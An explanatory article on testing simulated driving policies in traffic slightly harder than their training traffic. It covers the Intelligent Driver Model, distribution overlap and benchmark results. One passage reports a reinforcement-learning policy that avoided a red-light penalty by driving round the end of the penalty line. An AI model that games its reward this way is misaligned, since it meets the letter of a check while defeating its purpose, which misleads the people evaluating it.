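# Testing driving policies in traffic slightly harder than their training traffic

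## How driving policies are trained and tested in simulated traffic

A driving policy is the program in an automated car that turns what the car observes into steering and speed. Developers train and test policies largely in simulation, where crashes do no harm and a computer can run through years of driving in an hour. One simulated car, the ego vehicle, follows the policy under test. The others are background vehicles, controlled by a traffic model, which can be a rule, a recording or a learned policy.

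A driving policy's results in simulation depend heavily on how the background vehicles behave. A policy may do well because it can handle other drivers in general, or because it has overfitted to the simulated drivers in its training, and only the general ability carries over to real streets. One way to tell which is to test the policy in traffic of the same kind as its training traffic, but slightly denser and with slightly more assertive drivers.

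A test in slightly harder traffic has to be closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions change what happens next in the simulation. If the policy brakes late, the ego vehicle is closer to the car in front a tenth of a second later, and the policy has to respond from there. In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle follows a path recorded from a human driver, and the tester measures how far the policy's plans depart from that path. A policy can do well on an open-loop test and still drive badly, because its mistakes don't affect the situations it faces later in the test.

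### CARLA, nuPlan and PufferDrive

CARLA is an open-source simulator that runs on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. It draws streets, weather and pedestrians in detail and gives a policy simulated cameras, radar and laser scanners. Its Traffic Manager module steers the background vehicles, and CARLA's documentation recommends it for filling a town with realistic traffic and customizing how that traffic behaves. The detail slows the simulation, and Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, consider photorealistic simulators of this kind less suitable for training that needs enormous amounts of practice.

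nuPlan is a collection of recorded drives with a simulator and a scoring scheme attached. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, all of it with people at the wheel. A closed-loop test starts from a recorded moment and then hands the ego vehicle to the policy. The score for a scene multiplies a few basic requirements, such as staying on the drivable area and causing no collision, by a weighted average of finer qualities such as comfort and progress. A policy that leaves the road gets zero for that scene, however smoothly it drove up to then.

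PufferDrive represents cars as rectangles and road markings as line segments, without rendering images. This makes the simulation very fast. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 300,000 training steps a second on a single graphics processor. Training on 10,000 recorded scenes took roughly 24 hours in GPUDrive, an earlier simulator, and takes about 15 minutes in PufferDrive. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), each recording lasts nine seconds, which the simulator divides into 90 steps. Every simulated car starts where its recorded counterpart started, and its goal is the counterpart's last recorded position.

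### How a policy learns to drive

In imitation learning, a neural network learns from recordings to reproduce what a human driver did in each situation. Its best-known weakness is drift. A small error takes the car slightly off the recorded paths, where the network has less relevant training data, so it makes a larger error, and the errors compound. Karnchanachari and colleagues say this is why imitation often generalizes poorly.

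Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a score instead of examples. The policy tries actions in the simulator and receives rewards and penalties, such as a small reward for reaching the next waypoint and a penalty for hitting a car or the edge of the road. A training algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that scored higher. The usual algorithm in driving research is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy.

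Such a policy has no demonstrations of driving to copy, so it learns whatever its simulator rewards. Sisask and colleagues modelled a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, and their policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving round the end of it. They attribute about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this behaviour. A policy can exploit regularities in simulated drivers' behaviour as well as flaws in the simulated road.

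Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars. The traffic therefore improves as the policy does, and developers need no examples of human driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case, a policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in a simulator called Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues used the same method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each training episode puts 32 vehicles, a tenth of them parked, into a 200-metre square. The faster of their two networks trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving in eight to ten days on one graphics processor.

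Copies of one policy with one set of rewards would all drive alike, so both projects give each car its own random reward weights and include them in its input. A car with a high collision weight puts avoiding crashes ahead of almost everything else, while one with a weight near zero largely ignores them and keeps to the middle of its lane. The same network can therefore drive in a range of styles, although they all come from one training run.

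### What moves the background vehicles

The simplest traffic model replays a recording, with each background vehicle repeating the path that a real car took. These vehicles drive like humans, but they do not react to the ego vehicle. If the policy brakes where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind drives into it. The surrounding traffic becomes less realistic as the scene runs longer and the policy departs further from the recording.

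Rule-based traffic reacts to the ego vehicle. nuPlan uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its target speed and the gap to the car ahead. Background vehicles start with their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the centre line of their lane and slow down for anything in front of them, including the ego vehicle. Karnchanachari and colleagues say that this reduces false collisions and lets scenes play out for longer. Only vehicles use the IDM. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded paths because their behaviour is hard to model.

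The IDM does not model lane changes, so simulators that need them add a second rule. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) use one named MOBIL in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*. A car changes lanes if its own gain in acceleration, plus a fraction of its neighbours' gain or loss, exceeds a threshold. They set this fraction, called the politeness factor, to 0.5. A safety condition rules out any change that would force another car to brake uncomfortably hard.

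Learned traffic also reacts to the ego vehicle, in ways that depend on how it was trained. In self-play, the trained policy also drives the background vehicles. Other traffic models learn by imitating recorded driving. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, use a network named SMART, which learned from the Waymo recordings to predict the next half-second of movement for every car in the scene at once. The simulator runs that half-second before the network makes its next prediction, so the cars respond to the ego vehicle every half-second. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces a set of training tools that includes the company's own learned traffic model, whose cars also react to the ego vehicle.

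Reactive traffic does not necessarily drive like people. Distelzweig and colleagues compared the models on a standard measure of realism, on which human recordings score 0.80 and random movement scores 0.41. In their set of busy scenes, SMART scored 0.74, the IDM 0.67 and a plain self-play policy 0.64. Testers who choose reactive traffic over recordings therefore give up some realism, and they give up more with the IDM than with a good imitation model. The IDM is still the usual choice because it takes little computation and its cars' behavior is easy to predict.

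### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2008), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, a study of jams on German freeways whose journal version dates from 2000, used the formula to reproduce how congestion forms. In its common form it reads:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

with

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

The left-hand side is the car's acceleration. The values in the table are those that Distelzweig and colleagues chose, following nuPlan closely.

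| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Distelzweig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| v | the car's present speed | changes from moment to moment |
| s | gap to the car ahead, bumper to bumper | changes from moment to moment |
| Δv | closing speed: the car's own speed minus that of the car ahead | changes from moment to moment |
| s\* | gap the formula aims for at this moment | follows from the second equation |
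| v₀ | target speed | 15 m/s |
| T | headway | 1.5 s |
| s₀ | gap in standing traffic | 1 m |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |
| δ | exponent that sets how acceleration fades near the target speed | 4 |

Two of these parameters determine most of what a passenger would recognize as driving style. The target speed v₀ is the speed at which the car drives when nothing is in its way. The headway T is the gap it keeps to the car ahead, in seconds of travel. For their freeway simulations, Treiber and colleagues took 1.6 s as a typical headway, slightly less than the 1.8 s that German authorities suggested.

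The bracket equals 1, which represents full acceleration, minus two terms. The first, (v/v₀)^δ, grows as the car nears its target speed and equals 1 when it gets there, so on an empty road the acceleration falls to zero at that speed. The second, (s\*/s)², grows as the actual gap s shrinks relative to the desired gap s\*. The car brakes when the two terms add up to more than 1.

Take a car stuck behind a leader that holds a steady 15 m/s, with s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s. The two cars travel at the same speed, so Δv is zero and the last part of s\* drops out. What remains is

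s\* = 2 + 15 × 1.5 = 24.5 m.

The car settles at a gap a little longer than s\*, because the whole bracket must be zero: s = s\*/√(1 − (v/v₀)^δ). With δ = 4, this gap is 25.3 m for a target speed of 30 m/s and 29.6 m for 20 m/s. For a target speed of 15 m/s there is no settled gap, since the car is already at its target speed and does not accelerate to get closer. The figure of about 24.5 m therefore holds for a car that its leader keeps well below its target speed. If every car is 5 m long and keeps a 24.5 m gap, there is one car every 29.5 m, which gives a traffic density of about 34 cars per kilometre of lane.

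Closing speed matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the ego vehicle, travelling at 10 m/s, pulls into the lane 24.5 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. With a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², the last term of s\* adds 26.5 m, which raises the desired gap to 51 m. For a target speed of 30 m/s, the car then brakes at about 3.4 m/s², although roughly 0.5 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact. Treiber and colleagues designed the model to react this strongly to closing speed, and they credit this reaction with preventing collisions between the simulated cars.

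### One traffic model for training and scoring

Every IDM car with these settings responds to that manoeuvre in the same way. It never closes the gap to keep the ego vehicle out, and it never reacts late as a distracted driver might. A policy that meets only such cars in training can learn that pulling into a gap is safe because the car behind always gives way. Acting on this earns reward in the simulator, but on a real road the car behind fails to give way often enough to matter.

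Policies are usually tested in the traffic they trained in, so the tests do not expose this. Zhang and colleagues state that their simulation settings were identical in training and testing. They added ordinary traffic around the slow cars that their policy had to overtake, partly to keep it from overfitting to a fixed pattern, but all of that traffic follows one set of IDM and MOBIL parameters. *DriveZero* (2026) trains its reinforcement-learning policy on recorded nuPlan scenes, half with replayed traffic and half with IDM traffic, and then evaluates it on nuPlan, whose closed-loop tests include the same two kinds of traffic.

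Self-play studies tend to do the equivalent with their own policies. In the main evaluation of *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), the policy under test drives all 32 cars on 10,000 maps that it did not see in training, so the other drivers are still copies of itself. A separate evaluation on two other datasets changes the traffic by letting the policy drive only the ego vehicle, but the other vehicles replay their recordings and cannot react to it.

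Distelzweig and colleagues argue that most benchmarks use the IDM as their only reactive traffic and that developers often train reinforcement-learning policies against the same model, so these tests cannot fully assess generalization. In their own experiments, they found policies that had overfitted to the IDM. For example, two policies could each merge without a crash in 98 out of 100 scenes. One uses the other car's speed and spacing to predict whether it will yield, while the other merges regardless because the other car always yielded in training. The two policies get the same score as long as the background vehicles keep yielding.

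## What within-distribution robustness means

A test can distinguish the two merging policies only if its background vehicles sometimes do things that were rare in training. But if the traffic changes too much, the test measures how the policy handles unfamiliar conditions. How much change is too much depends on what counts as the training distribution, which can mean either the traffic settings the developer chose or the situations the policy encountered as a result.

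### Settings and situations

A setting is a number the developer controls, such as traffic density or a background vehicle's headway, target speed or lateral offset. Let θ be a full list of settings and p(θ) be how often training used that list. If every background vehicle always keeps a headway of 1.5 s, p(θ) covers only that headway. If the simulator picks a new headway for each car, p(θ) covers a range.

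A situation is what the policy has to respond to at one moment: the positions and speeds of nearby cars, the road ahead and the ego vehicle's own speed. Developers do not choose situations directly. They arise from the settings, the starting positions and the policy's own driving, since a policy that leaves long gaps will find more cars pulling into them. If d(s | θ, π) is how often situation s occurs when policy π drives in traffic with settings θ, the training distribution over situations is

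d_train(s) = Σ p(θ) d(s | θ, π),

where the sum runs over all the settings. This is a simplification, because the policy changes during training, but it is good enough for comparing a finished policy's training traffic with its test traffic.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) argues that the usual split into training and test data is misleading in reinforcement learning, because the policy's own actions determine what data it gets. The paper sorts situations by which policies can reach them. On-policy situations are those the trained policy meets when it acts normally. Off-policy situations are those it does not meet but another policy could reach in the same simulator. Unreachable situations are valid, but no policy can reach them from the starting positions used in training.

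One experiment tested a trained agent on Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man in which the player scores by travelling along every line segment on a grid. Filling in a single segment before the game began left the agent closer to completing the level, yet its reward fell by a factor of about ten. A neural network can therefore fail in a situation that looks almost identical to a familiar one. The same could happen in traffic, which is a reason to test small changes as well as large ones.

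An in-distribution test draws its settings from the training distribution p(θ), so each kind of situation comes up about as often as it did in training. An out-of-distribution test includes kinds of situations that were absent from training. A test of within-distribution robustness changes p(θ) to make demanding situations more frequent or somewhat harder, but uses only kinds of situations that the policy has already met.

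### From new random seeds to new kinds of situation

Suppose a developer trains a driving policy on headways from 1.2 to 2.0 s, leaving out those between 1.5 and 1.6 s. The developer can then run four tests of increasing novelty.

| Test | Example | What a good score is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | the same headways, with new starting positions | the policy has not memorized particular runs |
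| Unseen values inside the training range | headways of 1.5 to 1.6 s | the policy can fill in between familiar settings |
| Values just beyond the training range | headways of 1.1 s | the policy can handle somewhat harder traffic |
| New kinds of situation | a car stops dead on a motorway, which never happened in training | the policy can handle unfamiliar events |

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) measured how much the range matters, using simulated control tasks such as balancing a pendulum. Each task had a fixed version with default physical parameters, a random version with parameters drawn from a range around the default, and an extreme version with parameters drawn from bands on either side of that range. For example, the pendulum's length was 1 in the fixed version, 0.75 to 1.25 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.75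 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

Over six tasks, Packer and colleagues' basic PPO policies succeeded 78% of the time when trained and tested on the fixed version, and 71% when trained and tested on the random version. Their success rate was 48% on a combined measure of tests outside the training settings. The drop is this large partly because the researchers picked the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

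Driving studies also test policies outside their training settings, but they don't always call these tests out-of-distribution. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) tests its policies in traffic from very calm to denser than anything in training, and reports that all of them outperform a driver that follows the IDM and MOBIL throughout. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trains a policy in one CARLA town with 20 other vehicles. It labels the other towns out-of-distribution, but treats a test with 40 vehicles as a separate test of robustness to density. The policy's success rate fell from 0.57 with 20 vehicles to 0.33 with 40, a large drop for a change that the paper does not label out-of-distribution.

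### Held-out values and held-out scenario types

*Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) offers a clearer separation. It covers training background vehicles rather than an ego policy, but the same design applies to both. Safety engineers wrote 25 types of rare and difficult scenario, such as a sudden cut-in or hard braking. Each type has adjustable parameters, including the starting positions, how aggressively the troublesome car drives and how close another car must be before the troublesome car acts. Setting these parameters produces a concrete scenario that a simulator can run.

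The 25 types produced 333 concrete scenarios, 167 for training and 166 for a test. Zhang, Tu and colleagues call this test in-distribution because the policy had trained on every type and only the parameter values were new. For an out-of-distribution test, they wrote 11 more types with new road layouts and behaviour, and generated 84 scenarios from them. In one, a car stops completely on the motorway.

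The RTR policy learned from recorded human driving and from the training scenarios. Its collision rate was 3.6% on the held-out values and 5.0% on the held-out types. The comparison policy learned only by imitating ordinary recorded traffic, so both sets were new to it, and its rates were 12.1% and 11.8%. Since the held-out types were no harder than the held-out values for the comparison policy, RTR's higher rate on them may come from unfamiliarity. But each of RTR's figures has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference could also be chance.

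Training on a type of scenario made a larger difference. RTR collided in 9.6% of cases on the held-out values when it trained on ordinary traffic alone, compared with 3.6% when its training included other examples of the same types. Testing a policy on new values of a familiar type is therefore different from testing it on a type absent from its training, even if the scenarios look equally difficult.

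### How a small shift changes what the policy meets

Scenario types are either in the training set or not, but a setting such as headway varies continuously. Suppose background vehicles in training have headways drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 s and a standard deviation of 0.3 s. One test lowers the mean to 1.2 s and another to 0.6 s, both with the same standard deviation.

| Traffic | Headways under 0.9 s | Headways under 0.6 s | Overlap with training |
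|---|---|---|---|
| Training, mean 1.5 s | 2.3% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Test, mean 1.2 s | 16% | 2.3% | 62% |
| Test, mean 0.6 s | 84% | 50% | 13% |

A headway of 0.9 s is two standard deviations below the training mean, so 2.3% of headways in a normal distribution are shorter. With a mean of 1.2 s, 0.9 s is one standard deviation below the mean and 16% are shorter. With a mean of 0.6 s, it is one standard deviation above and 84% are shorter. The last column gives the area that lies under both the training and test curves. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, this area is 2Φ(−Δ/(2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

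With 20 background vehicles in each episode, about 37% of training episodes contain at least one driver with a headway under 0.9 s. Over thousands of episodes the policy encounters many such drivers, but usually one at a time. In the test with a mean headway of 1.2 s, it encounters about three per episode. Its performance should drop only slightly if it has learned to handle short headways, but noticeably if it relied on them being rare.

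With a mean of 0.6 s, about 17 of the 20 drivers keep a headway under 0.9 s. The distribution also gives 2.3% of the cars a negative headway, which a simulator would have to discard. Training included drivers like these, but hardly ever a whole lane of them. The policy could then pass up a tight gap and wait for a better one, but here there may be no better one. Drivers who are individually familiar can therefore create an unfamiliar situation together, and a tester who checks only the range of each setting will miss it.

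### When training used a single setting

Many developers do not vary the headway. If every training car had a headway of exactly 1.5 s, then both 1.4 s and 1.499 s are outside the training distribution of settings. Packer and colleagues follow this reasoning and count training on a fixed version of an environment and testing on a random one as extrapolation. By that standard, every change to the traffic is out-of-distribution for such a policy, and "within-distribution" is the wrong name for the test.

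The objection is correct about settings but weaker about situations, because traffic with one fixed headway still produces many different gaps. The IDM car in the earlier worked example has a desired gap of 24.5 m at a steady 15 m/s, but only 20 m at 12 m/s. Gaps also shrink briefly when a car ahead brakes or another car pulls in. A test car with a headway of 1.2 s has a desired gap of 20 m at 15 m/s. The policy encountered 20 m gaps many times in training, and may have encountered them briefly at 15 m/s, but it never encountered a car that kept that gap at that speed for a long stretch.

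Mu, Zhang and Park (2026) describe a similar case in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*. Their policy decides when connected automated cars should change lanes so that they can travel together in closely spaced lines. In training, each simulated human driver had one of three fixed profiles, with headways of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 s. For the test, the researchers raised or lowered all the car-following and lane-change parameters by 5% or 10% and called the result out-of-distribution.

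The label fits the settings, since none of the shifted profiles appeared in training. But a 10% shift towards aggressive driving moves the headways only to about 1.8, 1.35 and 0.9 s, and only the last is outside the range of the original profiles. No reported measure changed by as much as 5% under the shift, and the changes were within sampling noise. The paper attributes this to the policy's input, which describes other cars by their distance and speed relative to the policy's own car, so a slight change in how everyone drives barely alters it. A separate safety check may also contribute to the stability by blocking any lane change that would leave less than 2.5 s to a collision in the target lane.

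In the same study, Mu and colleagues trained on traffic in which 17%, 25% or 33% of vehicles were connected, and ran the main test at 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. They present the test results as in-distribution although all three test values lie outside the training range, so such labels are a poor guide to how unfamiliar a test's situations are.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reaches a similar view from the training side. Its method, NOMAD, uses self-play to adapt a policy from one city to another and needs an estimate of the new city's traffic density. In an experiment adapting a policy from Boston to Singapore, the estimate could be somewhat wrong without much harm, as long as it stayed within a plausible range. The paper's explanation is that density affects only where cars start and where they are going, so moderate errors do not substantially change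 the interactions the policy trains on.

"Within" is therefore defensible if it refers to situations, and only to the extent that the situations in training and test traffic overlap. If a policy was trained on a single setting, the tester should check this overlap before using the word.

### Measuring the overlap

A fairly simple check is to run the finished policy in the training traffic and then in the test traffic, recording a few quantities at every time step, such as the gap to the nearest cars, their closing speed and their distance from the centre of the lane. Both runs must use the same policy, because its driving affects what it meets. The tester then sorts each run's records into a histogram and compares the two.

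Zhang, Tu and colleagues use a suitable measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to compare simulated cars with human drivers. For histograms P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

where the sums run over the histogram's bins. The result is 0 if the histograms are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they share no bins. In the headway example, training differs from the test with a mean of 1.2 s by about 0.11, and from the test with a mean of 0.6 s by about 0.53. For comparison, the distances that RTR's cars kept to the vehicle ahead differed from those of human drivers by 0.07.

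Separate histograms for each quantity can make two sets of situations look more alike than they are. In the example with a single setting, gaps of 20 m are common in both training and test, and so are speeds of 15 m/s, but the combination is common only in the test. The comparison should therefore use a joint histogram of the quantities that matter, at least gap and speed. This takes more data, since a grid of 20 gaps by 20 speeds has 400 bins.

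The divergence is also symmetric between training and test traffic, but a tester mostly wants to know how much of the test is new. The share of test records that fall where training had almost none measures this more directly. In the example, headways under 0.6 s made up about 0.1% of the training traffic, but they make up 2.3% of the milder test and half of the severe one. The limit on this share is a matter of judgement, but a test with half its traffic in a region where training had almost none no longer measures within-distribution robustness.

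### Tests that change the map, the weather or the car

Two studies from 2026 test robustness by changing other things. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Mercedes-Benz and universities, introduces a benchmark with two parts. The first part tests policies developed on nuPlan's recordings, without further training, on 1,182 scenes from drone recordings in four German cities and San Francisco. These scenes contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's. The second part adds random errors to the ego vehicle's acceleration and steering, so the car does not quite do what the policy commands.

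The scores below are out of 100. The background vehicles replay their recorded movements. The last column uses the strongest setting of an error that lasts about half a second at a time, as a crosswind might.

| Policy | Method | nuPlan test | New cities | nuPlan test with control errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 94 | 73 | 87 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 48 | 70 |
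| PLUTO | imitation with added rules | 93 | 37 | 63 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 90 | 37 | 53 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84 | 34 | 43 |

Four policies scored within four points of each other on the standard test, which Canevaro and colleagues call "within-domain", but were as much as 36 points apart in the new cities. The researchers relaxed several scoring limits for the new scenes because the original limits cut the recorded human drivers' score from about 90 to 65. The policies' scores would probably have dropped more under the original limits.

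These results show that policies with good scores in familiar scenes can perform very differently in new ones, but they don't show whether a policy had overfitted to its training traffic. The new scenes change the road layouts, the number of pedestrians and the local driving habits all at once, and Canevaro and colleagues leave separating these causes to future work. The background vehicles also affected the scores. When IDM cars replaced the recorded ones in the same new scenes, PLUTO's score rose from 37 to 63, and it moved from fourth place to second.

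Mallak and Maalouf (2026) do separate the causes in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. They describe each driving environment by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They measure the size of a shift by the number of factors that differ from training. They trained policies that steer from camera images, then changed one, two or three factors at a time.

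Going from rural to urban roads or from day to night reduced performance by about 31% each. Swapping cars for animals reduced it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%. When changes were combined, some pairs partly cancelled out, while changes of season and time of day were especially harmful together. A single average would not have shown any of this, and a single score in harder traffic is likely to have the same problem.

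Counting changed factors works for categories such as day and night but not for headway, because a fall from 1.5 s to 1.4 s and a fall to 0.6 s would both count as one change. The five factors also leave out traffic density and driving style, so a policy could do well in all of these environments and still depend on the car behind always giving way.

### A two-sided rule for test traffic

There seems to be no agreed standard for choosing the traffic in a test of within-distribution robustness. As a working rule, the test traffic should be at least as hard as the training traffic, because a policy's bad habits are unlikely to matter in easy traffic. It should also not be so aggressive that a tester can't tell who caused a crash, since a tester learns little about the policy from a crash that no driver could have avoided.

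In the headway example, a test with a mean of 1.2 s meets the lower limit, but one with a mean of 1.8 s does not. The tester can't calculate the upper limit from the training distribution alone, because it also depends on the speed, the road and how the other drivers react. To find it, the tester has to run a reference policy (a second, independent driver) in the same traffic and apply a stated rule for at-fault collisions. Both limits apply to the traffic as a whole. A modest cut in headway and a modest rise in density may each be acceptable alone but together leave no gap that any driver could use.

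## Why the test should not be easier than training

Test traffic should be at least as hard as training traffic because a robustness test must be able to expose a policy's weaknesses. Otherwise, the policy would score well whether or not it had them. The relevant weaknesses are in how the policy handles other drivers, so they appear only when the ego vehicle and another car affect each other, for instance when both try to move into the same gap. Easier traffic has fewer of these encounters, so a good score there is weak evidence of robustness.

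The step about easier traffic is the most doubtful part of the argument, because a tester cannot always tell from the settings which traffic is easier.

### How rare encounters hide a weakness

The earlier headway example, with a training mean of 1.5 s and a standard deviation of 0.3 s, can show how much less likely a test is to reveal a policy's faults in easier traffic. Suppose a policy pulls in front of other cars expecting them to make room, and this causes a crash with one in ten of the drivers who keep a headway under 0.9 s and never with anyone else. If the ego vehicle pulls in front of each of 20 background vehicles once, and a share p of them keep such short headways, the chance of a crash in a run is 1 − (1 − 0.1p)²⁰.

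| Traffic | Drivers with headways under 0.9 s, per run | Runs with a crash | Crashes expected in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, mean 1.8 s | 0.03 | 0.3% | about 0.5 |
| Training, mean 1.5 s | 0.5 | 4.5% | 9 |
| Harder, mean 1.2 s | 3.2 | 27% | 55 |

The policy has the same weakness in all three rows. In the easier traffic, however, 200 runs have a 58% chance of producing no crashes, the same result as a policy without the weakness. A tester could compensate with more runs, but would need about 3,300 to get the nine crashes that training traffic produces in 200. If the easier traffic contained no short headways, no number of runs would reveal the weakness.

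### Empty and busy roads in CARLA

The density test in *DriveVLM-RL* also included an empty road and two other policies, ChatScene-PPO and VLM-RL. The training traffic had 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 bicycles and 20 motorcycles, which follow closely and often cut in. The three policies differ mainly in their training rewards. ChatScene-PPO's reward favours smooth driving, while the rewards for VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL come partly from neural networks that compare the car's view with descriptions of safe and dangerous scenes.

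| Policy | Success rate with 0 / 20 / 40 vehicles | Collisions per run with 0 / 20 / 40 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.70 / 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.20 / 0.30 |
| VLM-RL | 0.77 / 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.50 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 0.90 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.60 / 0.80 |

A tester who tested only on an empty road would choose ChatScene-PPO, which reached its destination in nine out of ten runs. At training density, it did so in four out of ten and crashed in the other six.

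Each figure comes from only 30 test runs, covering three training runs and ten routes. DriveVLM-RL's lead at training density is five runs and could be luck. The rise in ChatScene-PPO's crashes, from 3 runs in 30 to 18, is much less likely to be luck. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the empty road hid a weakness than that DriveVLM-RL is the best of the three. An empty road is also the extreme case, so a test with 15 vehicles would presumably have hidden less.

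*SAM* (2019), an early study of policies that steer from camera images, reports a similar pattern on a CARLA benchmark called NoCrash. In the training town and weather, four policies succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs on empty roads, so testing there barely distinguished them. In dense traffic, their success rates ranged from 31% to 54%. Of two weaker policies, MT did better than CAL on empty roads (84% to 81%) but worse in dense traffic (13% to 42%).

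### How a few simple rules nearly solved Val14

A benchmark can be too easy even if its scenes contain many cars. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes covering 14 types of situation, which became a standard test for driving policies. The paper also introduced PDM-Closed, the rule-based policy in the *Shift & Drift* comparison.

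PDM-Closed assumes that everyone else will keep their current speed and direction. It then uses the IDM to generate 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds, between 20% and 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane (the centre line and 1 m to either side). It simulates four seconds of each candidate, scores them for obeying traffic rules, progress and comfort, and follows the best. If even the best would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

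PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 in IDM traffic, where three learned planners scored between 50 and 72. In replayed traffic it scored 93, one point less than the recording of the human driver.

PDM-Closed succeeds partly because it ranks its candidates with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score. But a good ranking can't add a manoeuvre that none of the 15 candidates contains. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and its forecast leaves out how other drivers will respond to it. It could not have scored 92 if many Val14 scenes had required changing lanes or predicting those responses.

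Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that lane-following with collision checks largely solves Val14. They also ran the planner on interPlan, a set of 80 hand-designed scenes with much more interaction, where its score fell to 41.7. A policy they trained by reinforcement learning scored 25 points below the planner on Val14 but matched it on interPlan. Because interPlan introduces new kinds of situation, these results don't show how the planner would do in slightly harder traffic. They do show that a weakness known from a policy's design can hardly affect its Val14 score.

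### When denser or bolder traffic is easier

More cars, or bolder ones, often make a test harder, but they can also make it easier in several ways.

One is a traffic jam. In the earlier worked example, IDM cars with a headway of 1.5 s travelled at 15 m/s with about 34 cars per kilometre of lane. At twice that density, the gaps shrink to about 9.7 m, and the cars must slow to about 5 m/s to keep their headway. A car braking at 2 m/s² needs 56 m to stop from 15 m/s but less than 7 m from 5 m/s. The ego vehicle has more neighbours but little to do except follow the car in front, and a mistake is less likely to end in a serious crash. In the *DriveVLM-RL* test, ChatScene-PPO crashed more often as density rose, but its average speed at impact fell from 8.9 km/h on the empty road to 4.8 km/h with 40 vehicles.

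*Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mirchevska, Werling and Boedecker, 2022) compared the average speeds of driving policies on a three-lane motorway with 10 to 80 other vehicles, using ten scenarios for each number of vehicles. In a few of the scenarios with 50 vehicles, the random starting positions happened to produce a jam, so every policy had to follow slower cars. Being good at finding gaps doesn't help a policy when there are none. The number of vehicles was also a poor measure of the traffic the policies faced, because it mattered where the vehicles started.

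Fast traffic can also drive away from the ego vehicle. *B-GAP* (Mavrogiannis, Chandra and Manocha, 2020) simulated a four-lane motorway with conservative and aggressive drivers. The aggressive drivers kept a headway of 1.2 s instead of 1.5 s, accelerated and braked harder, and ignored the effect of their lane changes on others. One policy trained only among cars that followed the simulator's default IDM behaviour had fewer collisions when the traffic was aggressive, both with 5 vehicles on the road and with 40. The researchers explain that the aggressive cars sped off and the slower ego vehicle was "left behind" with empty road around it. A tester who looked only at the settings and the collision rate would have mistaken this for robustness.

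Mavrogiannis and colleagues trained a second policy in traffic with varied driving styles. It crashed more often among a mixture of aggressive and conservative drivers than when the drivers were all aggressive or all conservative. Traffic therefore does not get steadily harder as the share of aggressive drivers increases.

Distelzweig and colleagues report the clearest figures. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, includes aggressive and cautious background vehicles, and they ran five planners against each type in the same 1,000 busy scenes. The scores are out of 100.

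| Planner | Score, aggressive traffic | Score, cautious traffic | At-fault collisions, aggressive traffic | At-fault collisions, cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 34.0 | 16.5 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| IDM | 19.6 | 12.4 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| SMART | 34.9 | 21.5 | 1.7% | 15.3% |
| Self-play policy | 58.4 | 44.3 | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| PDM-Closed with self-play policy as backup | 64.0 | 47.6 | 0.2% | 1.7% |

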